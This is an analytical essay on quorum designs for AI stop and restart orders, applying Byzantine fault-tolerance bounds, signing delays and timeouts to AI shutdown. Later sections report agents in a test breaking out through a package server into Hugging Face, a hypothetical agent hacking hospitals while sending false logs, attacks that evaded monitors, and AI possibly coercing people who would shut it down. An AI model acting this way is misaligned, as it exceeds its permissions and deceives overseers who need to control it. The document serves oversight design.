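Two quorums of q keyholders have 2q places between them, but there are only n keyholders to fill them. At least 2q − n keyholders must therefore belong to both. With seven keyholders and quorums of five, the overlap is at least three. If up to f keyholders are corrupted, all of them may be in the overlap and sign both orders, so the overlap must be larger than f:

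2q − n ≥ f + 1.

The corrupted keyholders may also refuse to sign anything, so the rest must be able to form a quorum without them, which requires q ≤ n − f. Putting the largest allowed value of q into the first condition gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, or

n ≥ 3f + 1.

With n keyholders, of whom up to f may be corrupted, the smallest quorum that prevents conflicting stop and restart orders is (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up. A system needs four keyholders and quorums of three to withstand one corrupted keyholder, or seven keyholders and quorums of five to withstand two. A one-way stop needs only three keyholders in the first case and five in the second.

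Overlap prevents contradictory certificates, but it doesn't guarantee that the keyholders will produce one. If four of the seven sign stop 8 and three sign restart 8, neither order gets the five signatures it needs, and the honest keyholders cannot sign the other order. They have to try again with number 9. Ensuring that some attempt eventually succeeds is a consensus problem.

### Why signatures do not remove the bound

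*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) made the number 3f + 1 famous. In the problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and it must be the commander's order if the commander is loyal. The paper showed that withstanding f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals when messages are unsigned.

The difficulty already appears with three generals, a commander and two lieutenants. One lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the other reports that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying. If orders are signed, he can ask to see the signed order, and Lamport and colleagues showed that the problem then has a solution for any number of traitors. Stop and restart orders are signed, so the difficulty with unsigned orders is not the reason they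 need 3f + 1 keyholders.

However, the solution with signatures assumes that a general can detect a missing message, which requires a known limit on message delays. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer dropped that assumption in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) and proved that consensus under partial synchrony requires at least 3t + 1 participants to withstand t Byzantine faults, with or without signatures.

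Their proof is easy to adapt to stop and restart orders. Suppose six keyholders, divided into pairs P, Q and R, use a protocol that can withstand the corruption of any two of them.

- If all six favour a stop but R has crashed, P and Q must eventually settle on the stop without R.
- If all six favour a restart but P has crashed, Q and R must eventually settle on the restart without P.
- Now suppose P favours a stop, R favours a restart, and both members of Q are corrupted. The network delays every message between P and R. Q behaves towards P as if it favoured a stop, and towards R as if it favoured a restart.

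In the last case, P sees exactly what it would see if R had crashed, so it settles on the stop. R sees what it would see if P had crashed, so it settles on the restart. Q signed both orders with its own keys, so it forged no signatures.

The same bound applies to storing data, even when the servers don't try to reach consensus. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) studies servers that keep copies of a value, where clients write to one quorum and read from another. If the data is signed, a reader needs to hear from only one correct server that has the latest value, and suitable quorums exist exactly when n > 3f. If the data is unsigned, the reader can believe only what at least f + 1 servers report. The overlap between quorums must then contain at least 2f + 1 servers, and n must exceed 4f.

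One of their examples is a directory of public keys. A faulty server cannot alter a signed entry undetected, but it can ignore an update and so hide that a stolen key has been revoked. A corrupted keyholder could likewise hide a recent stop from colleagues who are deciding whether to sign a restart. With seven keyholders and quorums of five, colleagues who ask any five for the latest order will hear of a completed stop from at least one honest keyholder. At least three of those five signed the stop, and at most two are corrupted.

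### Unequal quorums

A stop and a restart need not require the same number of signatures. Two stops don't conflict, so only a stop quorum and a restart quorum have to overlap. If a stop takes a signatures and a restart takes b, the overlap is at least a + b − n, and the condition becomes

a + b ≥ n + f + 1.

With seven keyholders, two of whom may be corrupted, the two quorums must add up to at least 10. The next table shows the options, again assuming that each keyholder independently has a 5% chance of being unreachable.

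| Stop quorum | Restart quorum | Absences that block a stop | Absences that block a restart | Chance that a stop is blocked | Chance that a restart is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0.0006% | 30% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.019% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.38% | 0.38% |

A stop quorum needs at least three keyholders so that two corrupted ones cannot forge a stop order. But with a stop quorum of three, a restart requires all seven signatures, so one absent keyholder can block it. An organisation might tolerate a short absence, such as a flight, because restarts are rarely as urgent as stops. If a keyholder is corrupted or permanently loses their key, however, the system stays halted indefinitely.

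Quorums of four and six are a milder version of the same choice, but two uncooperative keyholders can still prevent a restart. The organisation would need a way to replace them, and whoever controls the replacements could gain the power to restart the system. Only quorums of five and five let the honest keyholders issue both stop and restart orders when two corrupted ones refuse to sign.

### Letting a stop outrank a restart

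A designer might avoid large quorums by deciding in advance which order takes precedence. For example, each restart could open a new numbered period, and each stop could name the period it ends. An enforcement point then finds the latest period for which it has a restart certificate and runs the workload unless it also has a stop certificate for that period.

If a restart certificate and a stop certificate for period 8 are both in circulation, every site that receives both ends up halted. A site that receives the restart first runs until the stop arrives, and a site that receives the stop first stays halted when the restart arrives. Within a period, the stop works as a latch, so the stop and restart quorums don't have to overlap, and three signatures can be enough for a stop. This conclusion applies the latch argument and is not a published result about stop orders.

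The rule does not settle conflicts between periods. Suppose a stop takes three signatures out of seven, a restart takes five, and the system is halted in period 8. A, B, C, D and E sign a restart that opens period 9. Before it takes effect, F and G learn that the engineers' repair has failed, and they want the halt to continue. They ask A to sign a new stop with them. A is corrupted and doesn't mention the restart, so F and G number the stop 8, the latest period they know of. The restart then takes effect, and the new stop has no force because it names a period that is over.

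F and G can sign a stop for period 9 once they notice that the system is running, but they need a third signature, and some damage may be done before they get it. This gap exists because quorums of three and five may share only one member, who may be corrupted. If the two quorum sizes added up to 10, at least one honest keyholder would belong to both. That keyholder would insist on numbering the stop 9 if they had already signed the restart, or, if they had signed the stop first, would refuse to sign the restart until the dispute was settled. This would require the large quorums that the rule was supposed to avoid.

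Keyholders could instead sign a stop for periods 8 and 9 together. This would cancel the restart in this example, but not a later one that opened period 10. A stop for all future periods would cancel that one too, but it would be a permanent latch. The rule could also delay each restart for an hour so that a new stop can arrive first, but this works only if the stop reaches every site within that hour.

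Malkhi and Reiter prove that even when quorums overlap sufficiently, someone who reads signed data while others are writing to it may get the last completed value or any of the values being written. A site that checks its status while a stop order is still on its way to the keyholders therefore may or may not learn of the stop. Overlap guarantees only that the site will learn of a stop once a full quorum has recorded it.

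### What reversibility costs

A designer may want to withstand different numbers of corrupted and silent keyholders. Let t_S be the number that can be corrupted without making contradictory certificates possible, and t_L the number that can be silent without blocking an order. If stops and restarts both take q signatures, the overlap must satisfy 2q − n ≥ t_S + 1, and the honest keyholders can finish only if q ≤ n − t_L. Combining the two conditions gives

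t_S + 2t_L ≤ n − 1.

For a one-way stop, the limit is t_S + t_L ≤ n − 1, where t_S is the number of corrupted keyholders who still cannot forge a stop. The next table compares the two for seven keyholders.

| Signatures required | Silent keyholders withstood | Corrupted keyholders withstood, one-way stop | Corrupted keyholders withstood, reversible stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
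| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | Not possible |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | Not possible |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | Not possible |

Requiring one fewer signature for both stop and restart orders lets a reversible stop succeed with one more keyholder silent, but it reduces the minimum overlap between the two groups of signers by two. If four of the seven keyholders must sign, one corrupted keyholder can join three honest ones in a stop order and the other three in a restart order. If three or fewer signatures are enough, honest keyholders can issue conflicting orders without a corrupted one.

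To make stops reversible, an organisation must either add keyholders or accept a higher risk of blocked stops. To withstand f keyholders who may either misuse their keys or stay silent, it needs f more keyholders than it would for a one-way stop. If it has seven keyholders and wants to withstand two corrupted ones, it must raise the stop quorum from three to five, unless it accepts a larger quorum for restarts. At the fault rates used earlier, this change makes a blocked stop about 600 times as likely.

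*Optimal Sharding for Scalable Blockchains with Deconstructed SMR* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses both limits in a design for blockchains, the shared transaction records behind digital currencies. The design divides a network into groups called shards. A shard that puts transactions in order must satisfy f_S + 2f_L < 1, where f_S and f_L are the fractions of corrupted members it can withstand for safety and for liveness. A shard that only distributes and carries out transactions needs just f_S + f_L < 1, because its members have no opportunity to vote for conflicting blocks. The design therefore leaves all ordering to one shard and gives the other work to the rest.

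Zhang and colleagues considered 1,000 machines, a quarter of them corrupted, and shards of 72 machines that stay safe with up to 57% corrupted. Under their design, a randomly chosen shard had a 99.99% chance of being able to make progress, compared with 34% under an earlier design in which every shard also ordered its own transactions. A stop mechanism could divide its work similarly, with a small quorum for stops and a stricter procedure for restarts, but the gap between periods would remain unless the quorums overlapped enough.

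The same limit, with its exchange of two for one, holds for reliable broadcast without signatures in an asynchronous network. *Brief Announcement* (Hirt, Kastrati and Liu-Zhang, 2020) sets separate limits on the number of corrupted recipients for consistency (t_c), validity (t_v) and termination (t_t), and proves that a protocol exists exactly when max(t_c, t_v) + 2t_t < n.

A quorum can stay safe with more corrupted participants if messages reliably arrive within a known time limit. *Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Momose and Ren, 2021) describes a protocol that stays safe with up to two-thirds of participants corrupted while the network is synchronous. It keeps the usual one-third tolerance for liveness, and for both safety and liveness under partial synchrony.

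### Letting each site choose its quorum

The table for a reversible stop has several usable rows, and different sites may prefer different ones. A hospital may want strong protection against contradictory orders, while the operator of an experimental agent may care more about being able to stop it when keyholders are absent. In *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum*, Neu, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) designed protocols that let each client, meaning anyone who relies on the results, choose its own quorum. They credit the limit to earlier work.

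Their general method adds one round of voting to an ordinary consensus protocol:

1. The voters run the ordinary protocol, which is safe and live if fewer than a third of them are corrupted.
2. When a voter sees a result, it locks on that result permanently and signs an extra vote for it. It never signs an extra vote for anything that conflicts with its lock.
3. Each client counts the extra votes and accepts the result once its own quorum has signed.

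A client with tolerances t_S and t_L can use any quorum larger than (n + t_S)/2 and no larger than n − t_L. With seven keyholders, an enforcement point could require five, six or seven signatures. If five sign a stop, sites that require five signatures halt at once, but a site that requires six waits for another.

The lock makes the full range available. Earlier flexible protocols counted the ordinary votes, so their safety depended on the overlap between a client's large quorum and the protocol's smaller one. If the protocol's quorum was two-thirds, even a client that demanded every vote was protected only while at most two-thirds of the voters were corrupted. With the lock, that client is protected as long as one voter is honest.

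Neu and colleagues tested their rules on records from Ethereum, a blockchain whose participants vote to make transactions final. Ethereum's standard rule requires two-thirds of the votes and is safe against 33% corruption. Raising the quorum to 99% makes it safe against 98% corruption. This added a modest delay in normal operation, with 95% of blocks becoming final within 30 minutes, 60% longer than under the standard rule.

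Delays were longer when many voters were offline. On 12 May 2023, a software bug took many of them offline at about 17:20. Clients using a 67% quorum could accept new blocks again at about 18:30, but those using a 99% quorum had to wait until about 20:50. During a planned upgrade a month earlier, participation never fell below 90%, so clients with quorums of 90% or less were not interrupted.

A client may lower its quorum during an outage and raise it again afterwards. This is sensible if the missing voters have only crashed, but if an attacker has silenced them, lowering the quorum may be what the attacker wants. An enforcement point that went from requiring seven signatures to five would withstand only two corrupted keyholders instead of six.

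The permanent lock could also leave clients with high quorums waiting forever unless someone repaired the system from outside. This could happen if more than a third of the voters are corrupted, because the ordinary protocol may then produce conflicting results and honest voters may lock on different ones.

Flexible consensus suits payments better than stop orders. Neu and colleagues consider only cases in which t_S is at least as large as t_L, because they see little use in a record that keeps growing but contradicts itself. They also argue that a delayed payment may do less harm than money spent twice. Many designers of stop quorums would consider delay the worse failure. With seven keyholders, a site can require more than five signatures for extra protection, but it cannot require fewer to make stopping easier.

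### From fault counts to probabilities

An extra keyholder can be useful even when it doesn't increase the number of faults the group can withstand. Under the 3f + 1 rule, for example, four keyholders and five keyholders both withstand one fault. In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) calculated how PBFT, a well-known protocol that tolerates Byzantine faults, behaves when each machine independently has a 1% chance of failing. The last column of the next table repeats the liveness calculation with the 5% absence rate used earlier for keyholders.

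| Participants | Quorum | Safe, 1% failure | Live, 1% failure | Live, 5% absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 99.94% | 99.94% | 98.6% |
| 5 | 4 | 99.9990% | 99.90% | 97.7% |
| 7 | 5 | 99.997% | 99.997% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 6 | 99.99993% | 99.995% | 99.4% |

Going from four machines to five makes a safety failure about 60 times less likely and a liveness failure only 1.67 times as likely. Five machines are even safer than seven. Under the limit on paired tolerances, four machines with quorums of three withstand one corrupted machine and one silent one, while five with quorums of four withstand two corrupted machines and one silent one, so the fifth machine improves only safety.

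If 1% of keyholders are compromised and 5% are unreachable, adding the fifth keyholder lowers the chance that contradictory orders are possible by about 0.06 percentage points but raises the chance of a blocked order by about 0.86 points. If both dangers arise equally often, the change is worthwhile only if contradictory orders would do at least about 15 times as much harm as a blocked order. Seven keyholders with quorums of five are better than four with quorums of three on both measures.

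Frank and colleagues also argue that the usual quorums are sometimes much larger than necessary. With 100 machines, a protocol may wait for 34 requests before it replaces a leader, to be certain that at least one comes from a correct machine. At a 1% failure rate, five machines chosen at random would have a 99.99999999% chance of including a correct one.

That argument doesn't apply to forged orders, because a thief does not choose keys at random. If 100 keyholders each have a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least five are compromised is about 0.34%. A thief who held five compromised keys could satisfy a 5-of-100 rule at any time.

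### Hardware that refuses to sign twice

The 3f + 1 bound depends on corrupted keyholders signing both a stop and a restart with the same number. Suppose each key sits in a tamper-resistant device that remembers the highest number it has signed and refuses to sign any other order with that number or a lower one. Any two quorums then need only one member in common, and it doesn't matter whether that member is honest. The overlap condition becomes 2q − n ≥ 1. Since q can still be no larger than n − f, the bound falls to

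n ≥ 2f + 1.

Five keyholders with quorums of three could then withstand two of them being corrupted, as they could with a one-way stop. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that an honest majority is enough to keep adding blocks in a consistent order if each member can send only one message per round, which goes to everyone.

A thief who controls the device can still sign one false order for each number, so the quorum must be larger than the number of corrupted keyholders. It must also be a majority, or two groups with no member in common could sign contradictory orders. With seven keyholders, a quorum of four would withstand three corrupted keyholders and three silent ones. Without the devices, the same rule would withstand no corrupted keyholders.

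Backing up keys is also awkward. If a keyholder restores a key on a second device that has no record of earlier signatures, the two devices can sign contradictory orders. A key that cannot leave its device avoids this problem but is lost if the device breaks.

The main objection is that one flaw can defeat many devices at once. Frank and colleagues note that services such as Signal's key recovery already rely on secure hardware from Intel or AMD, and that researchers often find vulnerabilities in it that raise the risk of attacks on a whole platform. With five keyholders and quorums of three, a single defective device is enough to allow contradictory orders, because two honest keyholders can sign a stop, two others can sign a restart, and the fifth can sign both. With seven keyholders and quorums of five, three keyholders would have to sign both orders, even if none of the devices works as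 promised.

Metere is more cautious, keeping the coordinators' keys in hardware but still assuming 3f + 1 coordinators, because a corrupted coordinator might sign conflicting statements with its genuine key. The hardware makes the keys harder to steal, but consistency doesn't depend on it as long as at most f coordinators are corrupted.

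## Prompt stops and timing assumptions

A reversible stop needs more signatures than a one-way stop, so collecting them takes longer. The liveness property sets no limit on that delay, so a halt after a month would satisfy it, but most organisations would want a halt within a fixed time.

### Stopping within a deadline

Suppose keyholders complete a stop certificate at time t, and the organisation allows D seconds for it to take effect. The stricter requirement is that the workload must never run after t + D.

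The deadline requirement is technically a safety property, because a violation is visible as soon as the clock passes t + D. It differs from the ban on forged stops in that a mechanism that does nothing satisfies the ban but misses every deadline.

In an asynchronous network, no message-based protocol can meet the deadline without also halting the system when nobody has ordered a stop. If the deadline D is 60 seconds and a certificate takes 61 seconds to arrive, the enforcement point can't determine in time whether anyone has ordered a stop, just as it couldn't with a broken link.

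Gilbert and Lynch remark that a message that takes long enough "may as well be considered lost". Extending the deadline D doesn't help, because messages can always take longer still. A lease can meet a deadline, but only at the risk of false halts.

A synchronous network allows a guaranteed deadline for stopping. If every message arrives within Δ seconds and a machine needs h seconds to halt its workload, the stop takes effect within Δ + h seconds.

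### What partial synchrony promises

Under partial synchrony, delays become bounded after some unknown moment, G. Suppose that every message sent after G arrives within Δ seconds, and that the sender repeats the certificate every r seconds until the machine acknowledges it. The certificate then arrives no later than

max(t, G) + r + Δ.

If r is 10 seconds and Δ is 2 seconds, the stop order arrives within 12 seconds of the last signature or of the network's recovery, whichever is later. An engineer still can't promise delivery by a set time, such as three o'clock, because G, the time the network recovers, could be a minute or a week away.

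Nobody can tell from inside the system whether G has passed, because a network that has worked well for a day may still fail later. But a protocol doesn't need the network to work well forever. Gilbert and Lynch describe systems that alternate between good and bad periods, where consensus becomes possible once a good period lasts long enough.

### The minimum time for agreement

Theorists measure the time needed to reach consensus in rounds. In each round, every participant sends messages, receives all the messages sent to it and does some calculation. In a synchronous network where up to f participants may crash, consensus takes f + 1 rounds in the worst case.

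One round of messages is too few for three sites if one of them may crash. Suppose site A proposes a stop but crashes after telling only site B. If B and C decided after that round, B might halt while C continued. In a second round, B tells C about the proposal, and both can then apply the same rule, such as halting if any site proposed a stop. More generally, f crashes can disrupt at most f rounds, so at least one of f + 1 rounds is free of crashes. After that round, all the working sites have the same information.

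Gilbert and Lynch report that consensus in an eventually synchronous network needs at least f + 2 synchronous rounds. Partha Dutta and Rachid Guerraoui proved this lower bound, and Dan Alistarh and colleagues later proved that f + 2 rounds are enough. Such a network can tolerate crashes by fewer than half the participants, whereas a synchronous network can tolerate any number.

With seven sites and up to three crashes, agreement therefore takes four rounds in a synchronous network, or five good rounds in an eventually synchronous one. If a round between data centres lasts one second, agreement takes four or five seconds. But a synchronous round must last as long as the slowest permitted reply, so if the participants are people who may take half an hour to answer, four rounds take two hours. A designer who needs consensus should run the protocol on machines and ask people only for their signatures.

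A synchronous system can decide faster if it accepts some disagreement. If up to m different outcomes are tolerable, it needs only ⌊f/m⌋ + 1 rounds to handle up to f crashes. With three possible crashes, allowing two official stopping points instead of one would reduce the minimum from four rounds to two.

A plain stop does not need these rounds. They delay only designs that require consensus before a halt, such as binding votes, all-or-none shutdowns and choices between rival stop and restart orders.

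### Waiting for signatures

People are usually much slower than networks. Suppose seven keyholders receive a draft stop order at the same moment and all agree with it. Assume their signing times are independent and exponentially distributed, with a mean of 10 minutes. A keyholder who hasn't signed yet then has about a 9.5% chance of signing in the next minute, however much time has already passed.

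With seven people each signing at a rate of one per 10 minutes, the first signature arrives after an average of 10/7 minutes. Six people remain, and the exponential assumption lets the calculation start afresh with them, so the second signature takes another 10/6 minutes. For n keyholders with an average response time of μ, the expected wait for k signatures is

μ × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)).

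The next table gives the results for seven keyholders. They are equally fast in every column except the third, which assumes that one of them takes an average of 100 minutes instead of 10.

| Signatures required | Average wait | Average wait with one slow keyholder | Chance of missing a 10-minute deadline | Chance of missing a 30-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 0.09% | Below 0.0001% |
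| 3 | 5.1 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 6.8% | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 10.9 minutes | 13.8 minutes | 51% | 0.37% |
| 6 | 15.9 minutes | 22.4 minutes | 80% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 25.9 minutes | 103.3 minutes | 96% | 30% |

The last few signatures cause most of the wait. Going from one signature to three adds less than four minutes, while going from five to seven adds 15. A slow keyholder makes little difference as long as the others can complete the certificate. Even if that person never signed, the average wait would be only 6.2 minutes for three signatures and 14.5 for five. If all seven must sign, the certificate isn't complete until the slowest keyholder signs.

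The deadline also determines who counts as unreachable. Each keyholder has a 5% chance of not having signed after 30 minutes, which is the absence rate used in earlier calculations, and a 37% chance after 10 minutes. A rule that looks reliable with a 30-minute deadline can therefore fail often with a shorter one. The 5-of-7 rule that makes a stop reversible misses a 10-minute deadline about half the time.

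These figures depend on asking every keyholder at once. If an official telephoned them one after another and waited for each to sign, three signatures would take an average of 30 minutes and five would take 50. When everyone is asked at once, adding keyholders without raising k shortens the wait. Three signatures take 7.8 minutes on average from a group of five and 3.4 minutes from a group of ten.

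The exponential assumption is too generous in one respect, since it allows some keyholders to sign almost instantly. If everyone needs at least five minutes to read the evidence, every average in the table rises by five minutes.

### Choosing a timeout

A timeout is how long a system waits before it treats silence as a failure. A short timeout causes false alarms, and a long one delays the response to a real failure.

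Suppose a machine checks its connection once a minute, and replies over a working connection take one second on average, again with an exponential distribution. A five-second timeout would produce about ten false alarms a day. A 10-second timeout would produce one about every 15 days, and a 15-second timeout one about every six years. Each additional five seconds makes false alarms about 150 times rarer.

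Delays in real networks are less regular. In the GitHub incident that Kleppmann described, messages took about 90 seconds to arrive, which would have triggered all three timeouts. Such rare disruptions usually matter more than ordinary variation, and measurements from normal days provide little information about them.

Some failure detectors lengthen the timeout after every false alarm, which doesn't suit a stop with a fixed deadline. An attacker who can delay messages could also deliberately cause repeated false alarms, making the system slower to react when a real stop is due.

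### Deciding whether to stop

OpenAI applies a timeout to the people who review its most severe monitoring alerts. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company expanded its use of automated monitors that examine models' written reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

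Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, had asked OpenAI about the incident. According to the reply by Casar (2026), OpenAI answered in a letter of 31 August that referred them to its published accounts. The reply called this answer insufficient, partly because OpenAI hadn't released its logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) mentions only the 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm. Issuing the alert has its own time allowance, so up to an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the decision to pause.

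The second limit has the same tradeoff as a network timeout. Suppose staff need an average of 10 minutes to rule out a false alarm, with the same exponential distribution as before. A 30-minute limit would then cause an unnecessary pause after 5% of false alarms. A 15-minute limit would raise that to 22%, and an hour would lower it to 0.2%.

The more important part of the rule is its default. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents were using a server for software packages as a message board and as a route into the network. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Apart from an interruption in early July, such tests continued for 22 days, until another alert on 19 July, and by then the agents had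 broken into Hugging Face.

Requiring a quorum of all seven signatures would have added an average of only 26 minutes to those 22 days. The people who could have stopped the test looked at the evidence and decided against it. No key was missing and no message was late, so this was not a blocked stop.

Under the new rule, responders must pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause it if the system had classed the alert as one of the most severe. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems. That is ample time for two half-hour limits, but the page would have prevented the breach only if staff had acted on it.

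OpenAI is also working on a system to terminate tests automatically when the people it pages don't respond within a short time. Silence would then lead to a stop, as it does when a lease expires. OpenAI's stated end goal, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

The delay from collecting signatures matters more when the rest of the stop procedure is automated. Waiting for five of seven keyholders adds about 11 minutes to a procedure that already takes an hour, but that wait would be almost the entire delay if a monitor can detect a problem and halt the workload within seconds. A designer might let the monitor pause the workload on its own and require signatures only for a longer shutdown or a restart.

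An automatic stop still depends on what the monitor detects. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, and half of the attacks escaped detection every time. Those results come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

### Deadlines in the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would set few deadlines for the stop itself. The current U.S. House of Representatives text would give a company up to 15 days to report an incident. Before ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to determine that a covered incident "has occurred", but the bill sets no time limit for that decision or the required consultations. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries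 an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

It also sets no fixed deadline for obeying an order. A company that receives one must act "as soon as practicable" to preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order. The shortest fixed limits apply to challenges. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to rule. If the Secretary doesn't rule in time, the request fails.

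In the terms used above, "as soon as practicable" is closer to "eventually" than to "within D seconds", so a log can't show exactly when a company broke the rule. That could make penalties hard to apply, because a daily fine has to start on a specific day. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Regulations that set a limit in hours would give auditors something definite to check, but a limit short enough to be useful might be impossible to meet during a network failure.

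The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

### Finding every copy

After OpenAI decided to stop, it still had to find everything that was running. Responders began halting ExploitGym tests after the 19 July alert. By 23 July, the company's teams had reported shutting down all workloads that used the family of research models involved. On 29 July, they shut down one more version of the model, which had attracted little notice because it handled little traffic.

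The search took ten days inside a company that controlled its own machines. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by the type of workload, agent or task. The tools would shorten the search but not change who may order a stop.

Finding a running AI system is harder outside the developer's own systems. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examine whether American authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. They note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The places where a dangerous system might be running are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those where it could have been trained.

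Their main example is an agent that a mid-sized firm has adapted for commercial cyber operations and runs in rented data centre space. Over several weeks, it gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the agent or its hardware. Much of the harm occurs before anyone knows the agent needs to be stopped.

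### Carrying out the order

Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
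| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | Many companies must act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
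| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Most of these obstacles would remain if every keyholder signed at once. Colgan and colleagues do list slow agreement about whether a system is out of control among the reasons the first five responses might fail. A lower threshold could help with that, but not with an uncooperative operator or an unknown credential. They also warn that a capable system might cause several of these failures itself by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

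Legal constraints also delay a stop. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly, and that if private companies refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The same criticism applies to a stop quorum whose designers have chosen k carefully but have no enforcement points in the relevant data centres.

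Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not stop its machines. On-site backup power kept data centres running through two recent grid disconnections. After a fire at a Virginia substation in 2025, data centres ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's newsletter *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, which cites the state's environmental agency.

Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. If an agent can move to new machines within an hour, then noticing the problem, deciding to stop the agent, collecting signatures, finding the machines and halting them must take less than an hour in total. Requiring three signatures instead of five would save about six minutes on average, which helps only if the other stages can fit into the remaining time.

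## Shared causes of failure and proof of misconduct

The fault counts used so far assume that any f keyholders may fail, and that each may either sign falsely or stay silent. Real faults follow more of a pattern. Keyholders may share a building, a software supplier or an employer, so one event can affect several of them at once, often in only one of those two ways. Frank and colleagues note that server faults cluster around software updates, that disks exposed to the same vibration or temperature tend to fail alike, and that attackers often compromise a whole class of machines.

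### Listing what can fail together

Malkhi and Reiter replaced the fault count with a list of sets of servers, and assumed only that some set on the list contains every faulty server. A designer can then list two servers that share a power supply without having to allow for every other pair failing together. *Interchain Timestamping for Mesh Security* (Tas and colleagues, 2023) goes further and uses separate lists for safety and liveness.

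A stop quorum also needs two lists:

- The signing list contains each set of keyholders whose keys one attacker might use together on a false order.
- The silence list contains each set of keyholders who might all fail to sign a genuine order.

A stop rule resists the signing list if no set of keyholders on that list contains a quorum. It resists the silence list if, for each set on that list, the remaining keyholders still include a quorum. A rule that resists both lists exists if and only if combining a set from the signing list with a set from the silence list never includes every keyholder.

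To see why, suppose that a set F from the signing list and a set W from the silence list together include every keyholder. When W is silent, all the remaining keyholders belong to F. The rule must let them stop the system, but then F contains a quorum and can forge a stop, so no rule works.

Now suppose that no such pair exists. Let a group of signers count as a quorum if it includes everyone outside some set on the silence list. Then if all the members of a set on that list stay silent, the remaining keyholders can still authorize a stop. No set F on the signing list can contain a quorum, because F would then include everyone outside some set W on the silence list, and F and W together would include every keyholder, which contradicts the assumption.

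F and W can together rule out every possible design even if they fail at different times. For example, a flaw might expose keys in March and a power cut might follow in October, and the same rule has to withstand both.

The sum rule is the special case in which the signing list contains every set of b keyholders and the silence list contains every set of w. Two sets, one from each list, can then include all n keyholders exactly when b + w is at least n.

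This proof applies a standard method to stop orders, and the closest published result is from cryptography. Hirt and Maurer (2000), in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, studied participants who compute a joint result without revealing their private inputs, using a single list of the sets of participants that an attacker might corrupt. If corrupted participants follow the protocol and only pool what they learn, perfect security is possible exactly when no two sets on the list together include everyone. If they may also break the protocol, no three sets may together include everyone. *MPC vs. SFE* notes that these conditions generalize the familiar limits 2t < n and 3t < n.

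Reversible stops also need a condition on three sets of keyholders. Suppose the same quorums can issue stops and restarts. If the keyholders in W₁ are silent during a stop and those in W₂ are silent during a restart, the two quorums can share only keyholders outside both sets. At least one of those shared keyholders must also be outside F, or members of F could sign both orders. A suitable rule therefore exists exactly when no choice of F, W₁ and W₂ covers every keyholder. This condition generalizes the limit on paired tolerances.

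### Five keyholders, one product and one building

Suppose keyholders A, B and C use the same signing product, A and B also work in the same building, and D and E share nothing with anyone. A flaw in the product could expose three keys, so a k-of-5 rule needs k ≥ 4 to prevent a forged stop. A power cut in the building could keep A and B from signing, so the rule also needs k ≤ 3 to avoid a blocked stop, and no threshold meets both requirements.

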